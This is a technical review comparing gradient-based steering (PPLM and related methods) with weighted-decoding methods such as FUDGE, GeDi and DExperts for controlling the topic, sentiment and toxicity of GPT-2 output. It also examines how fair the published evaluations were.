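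The same happens with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. One step changes every token's probability, and the probabilities of tokens with similar output vectors move together. This can be useful. When Dathathri and colleagues raised the probability of a list of science words, GPT-2 wrote "question" and "philosophers", which were not on the list, before the first listed word, "laws". But steering away from an insult can also make harmless words with similar vectors less likely.

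Steering can also promote a safe word that the base model ranked low. DExperts and FUDGE choose from the tokens that the base model ranked highest, whereas Dathathri and colleagues steered the model first and then sampled from the ten most likely tokens.

### Effects on later tokens

Weighted decoding affects later text only through the tokens it selects, so it has no effect when it picks a token the base model would have picked anyway. PPLM's changes to the stored keys and values remain in memory, where they can affect later tokens even if every word so far is one the base model would have chosen. Suppose PPLM has moved the value stored for "argument" by (0.3, 0.4), and a later token gives "argument" 20% of its attention. That token's attention output then shifts by (0.06, 0.08). Changes to the keys also alter how the attention is divided. Dathathri and colleagues describe the effect as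 a gradual reinterpretation of the past.

The changes also accumulate. With a classifier as the attribute model, PPLM updates the whole history for every new token. At ten updates per token, the prompt's keys and values change up to 200 times over a 20-token continuation. With word lists, Dathathri and colleagues got more fluent text by updating only the five most recent positions, so each key and value changes while at most five tokens are generated and then stays fixed.

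### Two anchors to fluent text

Following the classifier's gradient without restraint ruins the text. In the example, taking ten steps instead of one would move the hidden state to (4, 4), where P(safe) would be 0.996 and "left" would have a probability of 99.97%. A model in such a state tends to repeat one word. Madotto and colleagues report that steering for positive sentiment alone can produce strings like "great great great great great".

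The classifier cannot prevent this because it was trained only to separate toxic comments from non-toxic ones. Its training did not cover states that no sensible text would produce, and its score can keep rising in those states. Dathathri and colleagues compare the problem to image classifiers that confidently label unrecognisable pictures. They therefore tie the steered model to the unmodified one in two ways.

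The first anchor is a KL term, which the program subtracts from the attribute score before taking the gradient. The term is 0.01 times the KL divergence between the steered and unmodified next-token probabilities. Before the first update, the divergence and its gradient are both zero, so the term has no effect on that update. In later updates, it moves the probabilities back towards the base model's. This effect is weak with a coefficient of 0.01. After one step in the example, it is about 1% as strong as the classifier's effect. It matters more when steering promotes a token to which the base model gave almost no probability, because the divergence is then large.

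The other anchor acts when the program samples. With p for the unmodified probabilities and p̃ for the steered ones, the program draws from a weighted geometric mean,

new probability ∝ p̃(v)^0.9 · p(v)^0.1

Dathathri and colleagues found that exponents on p̃ from 0.8 to 0.95 worked well. In the example, an exponent of 0.9 changes the steered probabilities only slightly, from 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 to 0.69, 0.21 and 0.10. It has more effect on tokens to which the base model gave almost no probability. If steering raised a token from one in a million to 50%, taking all of that probability from one other token, the geometric mean would cut it to about 20%, and the token would still appear far too often.

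The same formula can be written as p(v) · (p̃(v) / p(v))^0.9, so PPLM's last step has the form of weighted decoding, with weights that come from the steering.

Neither anchor prevents large steps from degrading the text. In one series of samples about potatoes, steered towards science with only the step size varied, the text was still grammatical at α = 0.04 but collapsed into repetitions of the word "experiment" at 0.05. Dathathri and colleagues found that stopping the updates after the first 20 tokens could reduce such repetition.

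In the topic and sentiment experiments, some versions of PPLM also used a selection step that doesn't involve gradients. They generated ten samples at a time, discarded repetitive ones and kept those that the attribute model scored highest. The detoxification experiment used one sample without selection, so steering alone accounts for the fall in toxic samples from 63.6% to 4.6% after prompts designed to provoke abuse.

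Madotto and colleagues present PPLM as an approximation to Metropolis-adjusted Langevin sampling. That method takes gradient steps with added random noise and rejects some of them, and in the long run its samples follow a chosen distribution, here p(x) · p(a|x). PPLM adds no noise and rejects no steps, so its samples are not guaranteed to follow that distribution. PPLM's control strength also has no direct interpretation under Bayes' rule, unlike the exponent β in weighted decoding. How far PPLM departs from the base model depends jointly on the step size, the number of updates and both anchors.

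### Moving the last hidden state

PPLM's gradient has to pass back through the base model. RE-Control, a method by Kong and colleagues, avoids this by moving only the final hidden state, from which the logits follow directly. *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space* (2025) gives its formula as

next-token probabilities = softmax(W(z + u) + b)

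where z is the final hidden state, W and b are the weights of the base model's last layer, and u is the shift. The program finds u by gradient ascent on a value function, a small network that predicts the reward of the finished answer from the current state. This supplies the forecast that PPLM lacks, but the network needs training data, which Kong and colleagues collected with 349,000 prompts. *Pref-CTRL* (2026) keeps the procedure and also trains the value function on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

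Multiplying out the formula gives new logits equal to the old ones plus Wu, so steering the last hidden state is the same as adding a bias to every logit, which is weighted decoding. Weighted decoding can set each token's bias separately, but here the few thousand numbers in u determine the biases for the entire vocabulary. Because u doesn't change the stored keys and values, it affects later text only through the sampled token.

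Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *BarrierSteer*, move a hidden state in an intermediate layer and aim directly at unsafe chat answers. They train a small network b(h) to be positive for hidden states from safe answers and negative for those from unsafe ones. As in FUDGE, every position in an answer gets the label of the whole answer. When b(h) is negative, the program looks at how the hidden state moved between the previous token and the current one, and replaces that movement with the closest movement u that satisfies

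∇b(h) · u + α · b(h) ≥ 0

Suppose the previous state scored 0.1, the current one scores −0.2, and α is 1. The original movement lowered the score by 0.3, but the new one must raise it by at least 0.2. Applying the new movement to the previous state gives a score of about 0.3. A direct formula gives the answer without repeated gradient steps, and states that already score as safe do not change. Tran and colleagues state that their theoretical guarantees hold only if the learned boundary captures what is actually unsafe. That condition is hard to check, and a PPLM-style classifier that gives high scores to nonsense would not meet it.

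### TIDE: moving the prompt's embeddings

TIDE, Saglam and Kalogerias's method, changes the prompt's embeddings and leaves the base model's decoding unchanged. It adjusts the prompt as a whole, not token by token. Let X be the table of embeddings, with one row per prompt token, and let Φ(X) be the toxicity score of the continuation that the base model writes from X. Saglam and Kalogerias took this score from Perspective. Perspective returns only a number, so backpropagation through it is impossible.

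TIDE estimates the gradient by trial instead. It adds small random changes to the embeddings, generates a continuation from each altered version and compares the toxicity scores:

g = (1/N) · Σ [(Φ(X + μUᵢ) − Φ(X)) / μ] · Uᵢ

Each Uᵢ is a table of random numbers from a normal distribution, μ sets the size of the changes, and N is the number of trials. Saglam and Kalogerias used 16 trials for Llama 3.1-8B and 8 for the other three models. Suppose the original continuation scores 0.8, μ is 0.1, and two random changes produce scores of 0.6 and 0.9. The factors in square brackets are −2 and 1, so g = −U₁ + ½U₂. The program then updates the embeddings to

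X − η · g / ‖g‖

where η is the step size. This moves them towards U₁, which lowered toxicity, and away from U₂, which raised it.

Two rules limit the changes. First, if the cosine similarity between the new and original embeddings falls below 0.2, the program moves the new embeddings back to that limit. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Second, the program stops as soon as the continuation scores below 0.5, or after ten rounds. The first rule is loose, since a cosine of 0.2 corresponds to an angle of about 78 degrees. Even so, when Saglam and Kalogerias converted the final embeddings back into tokens, they always recovered the original prompt. The changes therefore alter what the base model writes without turning any word of the prompt into another.

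The gradient estimate is very rough. A twelve-token prompt in GPT-2 Large has 15,360 embedding values, and eight random directions cover little of that space. Under the usual approximation for smooth functions, the cosine similarity between the estimate and the true gradient would be about √(8/15,360), or 0.02, so the two would be nearly perpendicular. Saglam and Kalogerias acknowledge that, by standard statistical reasoning, the estimate needs many more trials, but suggest that a roughly correct direction is enough.

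The stopping rule may also explain part of the success. Each round produces a new continuation, and the program stops at the first one that scores below 0.5, so even random changes would sometimes work. A test with random steps of the same length and the same stopping rule would show how much the estimated gradient adds.

The theory behind the estimator assumes that toxicity changes smoothly with the embeddings, an assumption Saglam and Kalogerias say they cannot verify. Random sampling of tokens adds more noise. Their main experiments used a temperature of 0.1, where the base model writes almost the same continuation every time. At temperature 1, they averaged eight continuations for each score, so one round with eight trials took 72 continuations.

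TIDE scores a complete continuation, unlike PPLM's classifier, which scores unfinished text. It also works with any numerical scorer, so it does not depend on Perspective.

### Latent Reward Steering: moving sparse features

A hidden state holds thousands of numbers, and changing it to alter one property of the text can disturb others. *Latent Reward Steering* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) therefore adjusts a compressed version of the hidden state. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts a hidden state into a list of features, most of them near zero, and can convert the features back. The list has only ten features for a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters and five for one with 1.5 billion.

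The aim is correct answers to mathematics and science questions, not safety. A reward model learns from the features of successful and failed attempts to predict whether an attempt will end in a correct answer. As in FUDGE, every position in an attempt gets the label of the final result. During generation, the program encodes the hidden state as features z and takes several steps of gradient ascent on the predicted reward R:

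z ← z + α · ∇R(z) / (‖∇R(z)‖ + ε)

Here ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The program then converts only the change in the features back to the hidden-state space and adds it to the original hidden state. Replacing the hidden state with a full reconstruction would lose any information that the ten features cannot represent.

A gate limits steering to cases where the predicted reward is below a threshold or the base model gave its most likely token at the previous step a low probability, a sign of uncertainty. Without the gate, the smaller model's accuracy fell on five of six benchmarks, and the larger model's fell from 50% to 45% on AMC23, a difference of only two problems in a set of 40 competition problems. With the gate, both models improved on all six benchmarks, and the program steered 28% of the larger model's tokens in a sample of 200 problems.

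A detoxification method could use a similar gate to leave harmless passages unchanged, much as Einbinder and colleagues' variable λ does in weighted decoding. One cannot infer from mathematics problems how well this would work, and Li and colleagues say their method's effects in safety-sensitive settings are uncertain. To save time, their reward model scores single states during generation, although it was trained on sequences of states.

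Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas (2026), in *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features*, apply the same idea to attention queries. The base model first writes a response. Their method then moves the sparse features of its queries towards the average features of examples with the desired property. Changing the queries redistributes attention among existing values, whereas PPLM changes the values. In a task about finding paths through a grid, steering the queries had comparable success to steering the layer's main hidden state and disturbed the next-token probabilities less. "Safe" in that task means a path that stays away from walls, so the result is not evidence about unsafe text.

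### The boundary with fixed steering vectors

Many methods steer hidden states without computing any gradient while the model writes. *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra* (2026) gives the usual form,

h′ = h + λd

where d is a fixed direction and λ is the control strength. A common way to find d is to average the hidden states for texts that show some behaviour and subtract the average for texts that do not. Developers compute d once, and during generation the program only adds it.

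Gradients can help to build such a vector. Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *GRAINS*, start from 50 examples per dataset, each with a preferred and a dispreferred response. For every example, a technique called Integrated Gradients identifies the three input tokens that push the model most strongly towards each response. They mask each group of tokens in turn, record how the hidden states change, and extract the main direction that the changes share across examples. The result is one vector v per layer. During generation the program computes

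(h + λv) · ‖h‖ / ‖h + λv‖

which adds the vector and restores the hidden state's original length. All the gradient calculations come before generation, and v is the same for every prompt, so GrAInS is a fixed-vector method.

| Method | What moves | When the program computes the direction |
|---|---|---|
| PPLM | Stored keys and values | 3 to 10 times per token |
| RE-Control | Last hidden state | During generation, by gradient ascent |
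| BarrierSteer | Intermediate hidden state | Once for each state that scores as unsafe |
| TIDE | Prompt embeddings | Up to ten times per prompt |
| Latent Reward Steering | Sparse features of a hidden state | Several times per token, if the gate opens |
| GrAInS | Hidden states in every layer | Once, before generation |

In simple cases, gradient-based steering can give the same result as adding a fixed vector. In the two-number example, the classifier is linear and acts directly on the state that the program moves, so its normalised gradient is (0.6, 0.8) at every point and does not need to be recomputed for each token. Computing gradients during generation is useful only when the best direction depends on the text. It does in PPLM, because several layers lie between the altered keys and values and the classifier's score, and in BarrierSteer, because the safety boundary is curved.

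DeStein and Toxification Reversal, two detoxification methods that Saglam and Kalogerias compare with TIDE, also compute no gradient during generation. They find their directions by contrasting the base model's internal states in toxic and non-toxic contexts.

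## What did the first direct comparison find, and was it fair?

Dathathri and colleagues made the first direct comparison of the two methods in the paper that introduced PPLM. They tested how well each could keep GPT-2 Medium to a chosen topic or sentiment, and PPLM did better on both. They concluded that shifting hidden states works better than reweighting the output. But PPLM's scores relied partly on a selection step that they did not apply to weighted decoding, and the version of weighted decoding they tested was so simple that they called it a "weak baseline". In 2021, a better version of weighted decoding beat PPLM.

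### How the test worked

For topic control, GPT-2 continued 20 neutral openings, such as "The issue focused on", three times for each of seven topics, which made 420 texts per method. A list of words defined each topic. For sentiment control, it continued 15 openings, such as "The chicken", three times for positive sentiment and three times for negative, which made 90 texts.

For topics, the weighted decoding baseline multiplied the probability of each word on the topic's list by 11, rescaled the probabilities and sampled from the five most likely tokens. This raises a listed word's probability from 2% to about 18%, but raises one at 0.01% only to 0.11%, which is rarely enough to reach the top five. For sentiment, it multiplied each token's probability by a classifier's estimate of how likely the text was to have the wanted sentiment with that token added.

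Nine professional annotators judged the texts in pairs without knowing which method had produced them. They marked which text fitted the topic or sentiment better, with "both" and "neither" as options. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. The annotators also rated each text's fluency from 1 to 5.

One round of judging covered unchanged GPT-2 and PPLM, each with and without selection. A separate round compared weighted decoding with PPLM plus selection.

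| Round | Method | On topic | Fluency, topic | Right sentiment | Fluency, sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four versions | GPT-2 | 11.1% | 3.60 | 19.3% | 3.54 |
| Four versions | GPT-2 with selection | 15.8% | 3.68 | 41.5% | 3.65 |
| Four versions | PPLM | 46.9% | 3.39 | 39.6% | 2.79 |
| Four versions | PPLM with selection | 51.7% | 3.52 | 73.7% | 3.29 |
| Direct comparison | Weighted decoding | 35.7% | 3.48 | 18.9% | 3.67 |
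| Direct comparison | PPLM with selection | 47.8% | 3.87 | 61.1% | 3.75 |

In the direct comparison, PPLM outscored weighted decoding by 12 percentage points on topic and 42 on sentiment. On sentiment, weighted decoding did no better than unchanged GPT-2. Its topic texts were also less varied than PPLM's, with a distinct-1 of 0.29 against 0.36.

The sampling settings may account for some of that difference in variety, because PPLM sampled from the ten most likely tokens and weighted decoding from only five. Sampling from fewer tokens also lowers perplexity. A footnote in *PREADD* (2023), a paper on another decoding method, attributes FUDGE's low perplexity to top-k sampling, since the other methods in that test sampled from the whole vocabulary. Weighted decoding's perplexity of 32 on topic texts, against 40 for unchanged GPT-2, is therefore poor evidence that it wrote more fluently.

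### What selection added

PPLM's selection step kept the three highest-scoring texts from each batch of ten samples for topics and the single best for sentiment. Weighted decoding had no selection step.

In the round with four versions, selection added about 5 points to PPLM's topic score and 34 to its sentiment score. If it added as much in the direct comparison, PPLM alone would have scored about 43% on topic and 27% on sentiment, reducing its lead over weighted decoding to 7 and 8 points. With only 90 sentiment texts per method, an 8-point gap could easily be due to chance.

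Selection also hid a loss of fluency. Without it, PPLM's sentiment texts scored 2.79 for fluency, against 3.67 for weighted decoding. These scores come from different rounds of annotation, and the annotators were more generous in the direct comparison, where they gave PPLM with selection 3.75, up from 3.29 in the other round. With the same increase, PPLM without selection would have scored about 3.25. Even this smaller gap is hard to count in favour of weighted decoding, which had left the sentiment of GPT-2's text unchanged.

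Dathathri and colleagues concluded, mainly from the topic results, that changing hidden states is more effective than reweighting outputs. Steering raised the share of on-topic texts from 11.1% to 46.9%, while selection alone raised it only to 15.8%. They cited weighted decoding's lower score as further support, and argued that boosting listed words does nothing for related words that are not on the list.

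Choosing among finished texts differs from weighting tokens, however, so selection's poor result on topics is weak evidence against weighted decoding. On sentiment, selection alone did slightly better than steering alone, 41.5% against 39.6%, and its texts were much more fluent. Dathathri and colleagues explain this by saying that GPT-2 often produces the wanted sentiment without any control.

Selection also could not help as much in the topic test as in the sentiment test. If each GPT-2 sample has an 11.1% chance of being on topic, ten samples contain about one on-topic text, but the program had to keep three. Even a perfect selector would have scored only about 36%. In the sentiment test, the program kept one text in ten, and each had a 19.3% chance of having the target sentiment, so a perfect selector would have scored 88%.

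Some later researchers nevertheless left weighted decoding out of their comparisons because of this result. *Changing the Mind of Transformers for Topically-Controllable Language Generation* (2021) uses PPLM as its baseline because PPLM had performed strongly against weighted decoding with word lists.

### Weighted decoding won on two topics

The results differ widely between topics, which the averages don't show. The PPLM figures below come from the round with four versions, in which PPLM with selection scored slightly higher overall than in the direct comparison.

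| Topic | Weighted decoding | PPLM with selection | PPLM alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 63.3% | 40.6% | 28.9% |
| Military | 33.3% | 27.2% | 18.9% |
| Science | 40.0% | 61.7% | 49.4% |
| Computers | 40.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% |
| Politics | 35.0% | 69.4% | 71.7% |
| Religion | 28.3% | 54.2% | 56.9% |
| Space | 10.0% | 45.0% | 4.7% |

The word lists may explain some of this. Multiplying by 11 helps most when a listed word is already plausible. The long legal list includes words common in news reports, such as "court", "case" and "law". The space list has only 18 words, and GPT-2 is unlikely to produce "asteroid" or "galactic" after "In summary". A long list isn't enough, though, since the religion list includes "family", "music" and "choice", which do not make a text religious.

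The scores of 4.7% and 5.8% for PPLM alone are probably misprints. They are lower than unchanged GPT-2's scores on the same topics, and they would bring PPLM's average down to 33.8%, just below weighted decoding's 35.7%, but the paper's overall figure for PPLM is 46.9%. Reading them as 47% and 58% gives an average of 47.3%, which is much closer to the paper's figure. Yang and Klein later had other people judge unselected texts that Dathathri and colleagues supplied, and those judges found 45% on topic.

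### Why weighted decoding failed on sentiment

A classifier trained only on whole texts may misjudge unfinished ones. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) proved a version of this in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* for reward models trained only on comparisons between complete texts. This training doesn't constrain the scores of prefixes, so they can take any value. In the paper's extreme example, the model gives every prefix a score of zero and every complete text the correct score. It fits its training data perfectly, but in weighted decoding it gives every candidate the same weight until the last token, so the base model generates text almost as it would without control.

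The results for the sentiment baseline were similar. Annotators found the right sentiment in 18.9% of its texts and 19.3% of GPT-2's. An automatic classifier, trained on a different set of film reviews, scored both at 52.2%.

Still, the theorem shows only that prefix scores can be meaningless. PPLM also used a classifier trained on whole sentences, and steering with that classifier's gradients doubled the share of texts with the intended sentiment, so its prefix scores must have contained some useful information.

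Low control strength could be the other cause. Because the classifier averages over the whole text, the newest of 20 tokens supplies only a twentieth of its input. If a cheerful word raises the estimated probability of positive sentiment from 0.50 to 0.52 and a gloomy word lowers it to 0.48, multiplying by these scores favours the cheerful word by a factor of only 1.08. The baseline used the scores unchanged, which is a control strength of 1. PPLM normalised its gradients, so its steps were full-sized even when the gradient was small. Raising the classifier's scores to a higher power would have given weighted decoding a comparable chance.

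### FUDGE against PPLM

Yang and Klein repeated the topic test with FUDGE, whose classifier learns from prefixes to predict the finished text. They used the same seven topics, 20 openings and base model, and all methods sampled from the ten most likely tokens. They compared FUDGE with PPLM without selection, which removed PPLM's main advantage from the original test.

The automatic measure counted related words that were not on the topic lists, using the most similar unlisted word for each listed one. FUDGE averaged 0.59 of these words per text, PPLM 0.48 and unchanged GPT-2 0.22. The difference between FUDGE and PPLM was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04). Counting the listed words themselves would probably have helped PPLM. *Self-conditioning pre-trained language models* (2021) points out that PPLM tries to make a listed word the very next token, while FUDGE allows it to come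 later and so uses listed words less.

Human judges saw a larger difference. Yang and Klein recruited Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to compare 420 pairs of texts, with three workers per pair. The workers marked 74% of FUDGE's texts as on topic, against 45% of PPLM's, and rated the two about equally fluent (4.16 for FUDGE and 4.05 for PPLM). The two methods also had similar perplexity and distinct-1 scores. FUDGE only reweights outputs, so this is good evidence against the claim that reweighting is inherently worse than shifting hidden states.

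Yang and Klein also tested simple weighted decoding, which added 4 to the logit of every listed word. This multiplies each word's weight by about 55, compared with 11 in the original test. They had tried six strengths on a separate fantasy topic, and 4 was the only one that had a reasonable effect without destroying the variety of the text. On the seven test topics, weighted decoding still often repeated the listed words. Workers marked 49% of these texts as on topic, slightly more than for PPLM, but rated their fluency at only 2.50. *Plug-and-Play Conversational Models* (2020) describes a similar problem in dialogue, where weighted decoding was hard to tune and often reduced fluency when it improved control.

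FUDGE won two other tests, but these say less about where to intervene:

- In the poetry test, where FUDGE succeeded 44% of the time, PPLM never did. Yang and Klein found that PPLM's classifiers were very poor at predicting rhyme and metre. They suspect that GPT-2's last hidden layer does not make this information easy to extract, whereas FUDGE's classifiers work on the text itself.
- In translation from Spanish into formal English, an automatic scorer gave PPLM's output an average probability of 0.40 of being formal, against 0.48 for FUDGE and 0.41 for the uncontrolled model. Yang and Klein had to adapt PPLM awkwardly to make it work with a translation model.

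Each paper introduced the method that won its comparison, and inventors usually know best how to tune their own method. For the topic test, Yang and Klein used the fantasy topic to choose FUDGE's strength and took PPLM's texts as they were.

### How much does training on prefixes help?

FUDGE's win does not show how much learning from prefixes helped, because its classifier had trained on 10 million GPT-2 samples while PPLM's topic control used only a word list. The original baseline did not use a classifier for topic either, so misjudged prefixes could explain only its failure on sentiment. Yang and Klein did not test sentiment.

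Rashid and colleagues made a cleaner comparison between two versions of ARGS, a form of weighted decoding. One version's reward model trains only on complete texts, and the other's also trains on prefixes. Each prefix gets the label of its complete text, as in FUDGE. Both versions always chose the highest-scoring token, so random sampling did not affect the results. A separate reward model scored 100 outputs for each of three tasks, with higher scores being better. The fourth task, translation, used BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations.

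| Task | Complete texts only | With prefixes |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 1.57 | 2.06 |
| Helpful and harmless dialogue | −0.97 | −0.97 |
| General instructions | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| English–German translation (BLEU) | 29.4 | 33.2 |

Training on prefixes helped in three tasks and made no difference in dialogue, the task closest to safety. The gains are modest compared with the uncertainty, which is about ±0.2 for each summary score and ±3.5 for each BLEU score. In translation, the version trained only on complete texts scored below the uncontrolled model's 31.7, which suggests that poor prefix scores can make the output worse.

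It is also unclear what a prefix score should measure. FUDGE estimates how often a prefix leads to the wanted result. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) proposes scoring a prefix by its best possible completion instead. Training pushes the score of each prefix towards that of its best next token. For safety, this could be too optimistic. "He grabbed" can always continue with "his coat", so it would get a high score even if most of its likely continuations were violent.

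### PPLM's toxicity test

Dathathri and colleagues tested toxicity separately and did not include weighted decoding in that test. Four volunteers labelled 50 texts per prompt from GPT-2 and 50 from PPLM as toxic or not.

Toxicity fell from 63.6% to 4.6% on ten adversarial triggers, with a sharp drop for every trigger. These were strings of mostly unrelated words that a search program had optimised to make GPT-2 write racist text. The three ordinary prompts were single words naming an ethnic or religious group. The number of toxic texts in 50 fell from 5 to 3 for "Asians" and from 6 to 2 for "Jews", but rose from 4 to 5 for "Blacks". None of these changes was statistically significant, and the combined fall from 10% to 6.7% could also be chance.

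The ordinary prompts are closer to what users type, but they produced so few toxic texts that 50 samples per prompt could reveal only a very large effect. The triggers leave more room for improvement, but they may exaggerate PPLM's benefit. The search program had tuned them to the unmodified model, so almost any change to the hidden states might weaken them, even one that didn't point away from toxicity. Moving the hidden states the same distance as PPLM does, but in random directions, would show how much of the drop in toxicity came from the toxicity classifier.

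## Which method removes more toxic text from GPT-2?

Dathathri and colleagues tested PPLM on toxicity but did not compare it with weighted decoding. Three later studies compared the two methods on RealToxicityPrompts. In 2020, PPLM beat two crude forms of weighted decoding. In 2021, two other weighted decoding methods, GeDi and DExperts, each removed more toxic text than PPLM when every method was given the same number of samples. PPLM cut toxicity probability by about two thirds in one study and had no measurable effect in another.

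### PPLM against a word filter and vocabulary shift

Gehman and colleagues compared PPLM with their word filter and vocabulary shift. They also tested DAPT (domain-adaptive pretraining), which trains GPT-2 further on non-toxic web text and indicates what retraining can achieve. The table gives toxicity probability.

| Method | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts | No prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.88 | 0.48 | 0.33 |
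| Word filter | 0.81 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| Vocabulary shift | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| DAPT | 0.59 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| PPLM | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.05 |

PPLM has the lowest figure in every column, but it still produced toxic text for about half of the toxic prompts. Gehman and colleagues found 327 prompts that led every model they tested to produce at least one continuation with a toxicity score of 0.9. Many of these prompts were toxic themselves. The innocuous ones often contained an opening quotation mark or a phrase such as "full of".

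The PPLM row comes from a different set-up. PPLM used GPT-2 Medium, sampled from the ten most likely tokens, and generated 10 continuations per prompt. The other methods used GPT-2 Small, nucleus sampling with p = 0.9, and 25 continuations per prompt. Model size probably matters little, since without steering, Small and Medium had toxicity probabilities of 0.87 and 0.85 on toxic prompts, and both had 0.47 on non-toxic prompts.

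The number of draws matters more. If every prompt were equally risky, PPLM's figures over 25 draws would be about 0.81 on toxic prompts and 0.37 on non-toxic ones. Prompts differ in risk, so these are upper limits. On toxic prompts, the limit is no better than the scores of the word filter and vocabulary shift, so we cannot conclude from the published figures that PPLM beat them there. On non-toxic prompts, PPLM is slightly ahead even at the limit.

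The clearest evidence for PPLM comes from text generated without a prompt. Every draw starts from the same point and carries the same risk, so the correction for the number of draws is exact. PPLM's toxicity probability of 0.05 over 10 draws becomes 0.12 over 25, still well below 0.27 for the word filter and 0.31 for vocabulary shift. The remaining difference in set-up is that PPLM sampled from only the ten most likely tokens at each step. This may have removed some toxic openings, but Gehman and colleagues did not test unsteered GPT-2 that way.

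They also did not measure how fluent PPLM's text was. They checked fluency by measuring how well the controlled models predicted existing web text, and they left PPLM and the word filter out of that check. The ranking still influenced later work. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) also tests PPLM and describes it as the strongest decoding-based method in the earlier study.

### GeDi against PPLM

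Krause and colleagues tested PPLM more fairly and against a stronger method, GeDi. Both methods controlled GPT-2 XL, the largest version, with 1.5 billion parameters. Both used nucleus sampling and generated 10 samples for each of 5,000 prompts, 1,054 of which were toxic. Krause and colleagues also tuned PPLM for the larger model, choosing a step size of 0.20 after trying 0.10, 0.20 and 0.40.

They then collected human ratings on 100 "trigger" prompts, which looked harmless but tended to lead to abusive text. They started with prompts that had Perspective scores between 0.3 and 0.5 and that a second classifier considered non-toxic. They generated 32 continuations of each with GPT-2 XL and kept the 100 prompts whose continuations were most toxic on average. Three people judged each new continuation, and the majority judgment became its label.

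| Method | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | Toxic according to people, trigger prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.98 | 0.25 | 49% |
| PPLM | 0.94 | 0.15 | 30% |
| GeDi | 0.89 | 0.04 | 16% |

GeDi cut toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts by 84%, and PPLM cut it by 40%. Human raters also judged GeDi's text less toxic than PPLM's, and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.02). Fluency ratings were similar for GPT-2, PPLM and GeDi, between 4.07 and 4.19 out of 5.

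However, GeDi's advantage over PPLM depended on sampling. With greedy decoding, people judged 27% of GeDi's continuations toxic and 28% of PPLM's, compared with 60% for GPT-2 XL. GeDi may therefore be better mainly at preventing the toxic continuations that sampling occasionally produces. Unsteered GPT-2 XL was toxic more often with greedy decoding than with nucleus sampling (60% against 49%), which suggests that narrower sampling does not always make text safer, although that difference could be chance.

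The scores on toxic prompts are odd. GPT-2 XL reached 0.98 in 10 draws, whereas Gehman and colleagues' GPT-2 reached only 0.88 in 25. On non-toxic prompts, GPT-2 XL scored lower, at 0.25 against 0.48. Scoring each prompt together with its continuation would produce this pattern, because it would pull every score towards the prompt's own. This is only a guess, since Krause and colleagues describe the scores as those of the continuations. If it is right, both methods did better on toxic prompts than the table suggests.

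The class-conditional model that supplies GeDi's scores can also write text itself, under the control code for clean text. With greedy decoding on non-toxic prompts, its toxicity probability was 0.10, compared with 0.05 for GPT-2 XL and 0.01 for GeDi. GeDi's benefit therefore comes from comparing the model's predictions under the clean and toxic control codes, not from imitating clean comments.

The other test measured the effects of GeDi's weights and filter separately. The filter ranks tokens by safety score and keeps the fewest top-ranked tokens that together hold 20% of the reweighted probability. On the trigger prompts, an automatic classifier labeled 24% of continuations toxic with the filter alone, 13% with the weights alone and 8% with both. Krause and colleagues adjusted the settings so that all three versions had similar perplexity.

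### DExperts against GeDi and PPLM

Liu and colleagues tested all three methods on GPT-2 Large. They generated 25 continuations for each of 10,000 non-toxic prompts, using nucleus sampling with p = 0.9. PPLM was so slow that they ran it on only 1,000 of the prompts, also with 25 continuations each. They measured perplexity with GPT-2 XL.

| Method | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
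|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.527 | 0.520 | 25 |
| PPLM | 0.520 | 0.518 | 33 |
| Non-toxic expert alone | 0.485 | 0.464 | 41 |
| DAPT | 0.428 | 0.360 | 31 |
| GeDi | 0.363 | 0.217 | 60 |
| DExperts without the expert | 0.352 | 0.191 | 52 |
| DExperts | 0.314 | 0.128 | 32 |

DExperts cut toxicity probability by 75%, GeDi by 58% and PPLM by less than 1%. As in the GeDi study, comparing two models worked much better than generating text with just one. The non-toxic expert alone lowered toxicity probability only to 0.464. The size of the two extra models made little difference to toxicity. With GPT-2 Small in both roles, toxicity probability was 0.118, slightly lower than with GPT-2 Large, but perplexity rose from 32 to 38.

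GeDi's perplexity of 60 conflicts with its own paper, where people rated its text about as fluent as GPT-2 XL's. The settings Liu and colleagues used may be responsible. They followed the recommended ones, which include the 20% filter and a penalty on repeated tokens. The penalty, which the other methods did not have, forces less likely words into the text. Nobody has tested how much of the perplexity it accounts for.

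Liu and colleagues also asked people to compare DExperts with each of GPT-2, PPLM, DAPT and GeDi. Each comparison used 240 pairs of continuations from 120 prompts, and three people rated each pair. In all four comparisons, raters judged DExperts less toxic more often than they judged the other system less toxic. They rated DExperts about as fluent as GPT-2.

However, raters chose DExperts as less toxic only 10% more often than they chose GPT-2. This difference is smaller than the 75% cut in toxicity probability, which depends on the worst of 25 continuations, whereas each rater saw only one from each model. GPT-2 produced no toxic text in 25 continuations for nearly half of the prompts, so in many pairs the raters had no difference in toxicity to judge. A reader who sees a single continuation would notice a smaller benefit than the automatic scores suggest.

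Both methods also reduced toxicity in GPT-3. DExperts lowered the toxicity probability of the smaller Ada version from 0.515 to 0.111, and GeDi lowered the share of toxic continuations that the largest version produced on the trigger prompts from 57% to 21%.

### Why the results for PPLM conflict

PPLM's effect on non-toxic prompts ranges from large to nothing.

| | Gehman and colleagues | Krause and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
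|---|---|---|---|
| Model that PPLM steered | GPT-2 Medium | GPT-2 XL | GPT-2 Large |
| Draws per prompt for PPLM | 10 | 10 | 25 |
| Draws per prompt for unsteered GPT-2 | 25 | 10 | 25 |
| Sampling for PPLM | Ten likeliest tokens | Nucleus | Nucleus |
| PPLM's step size | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
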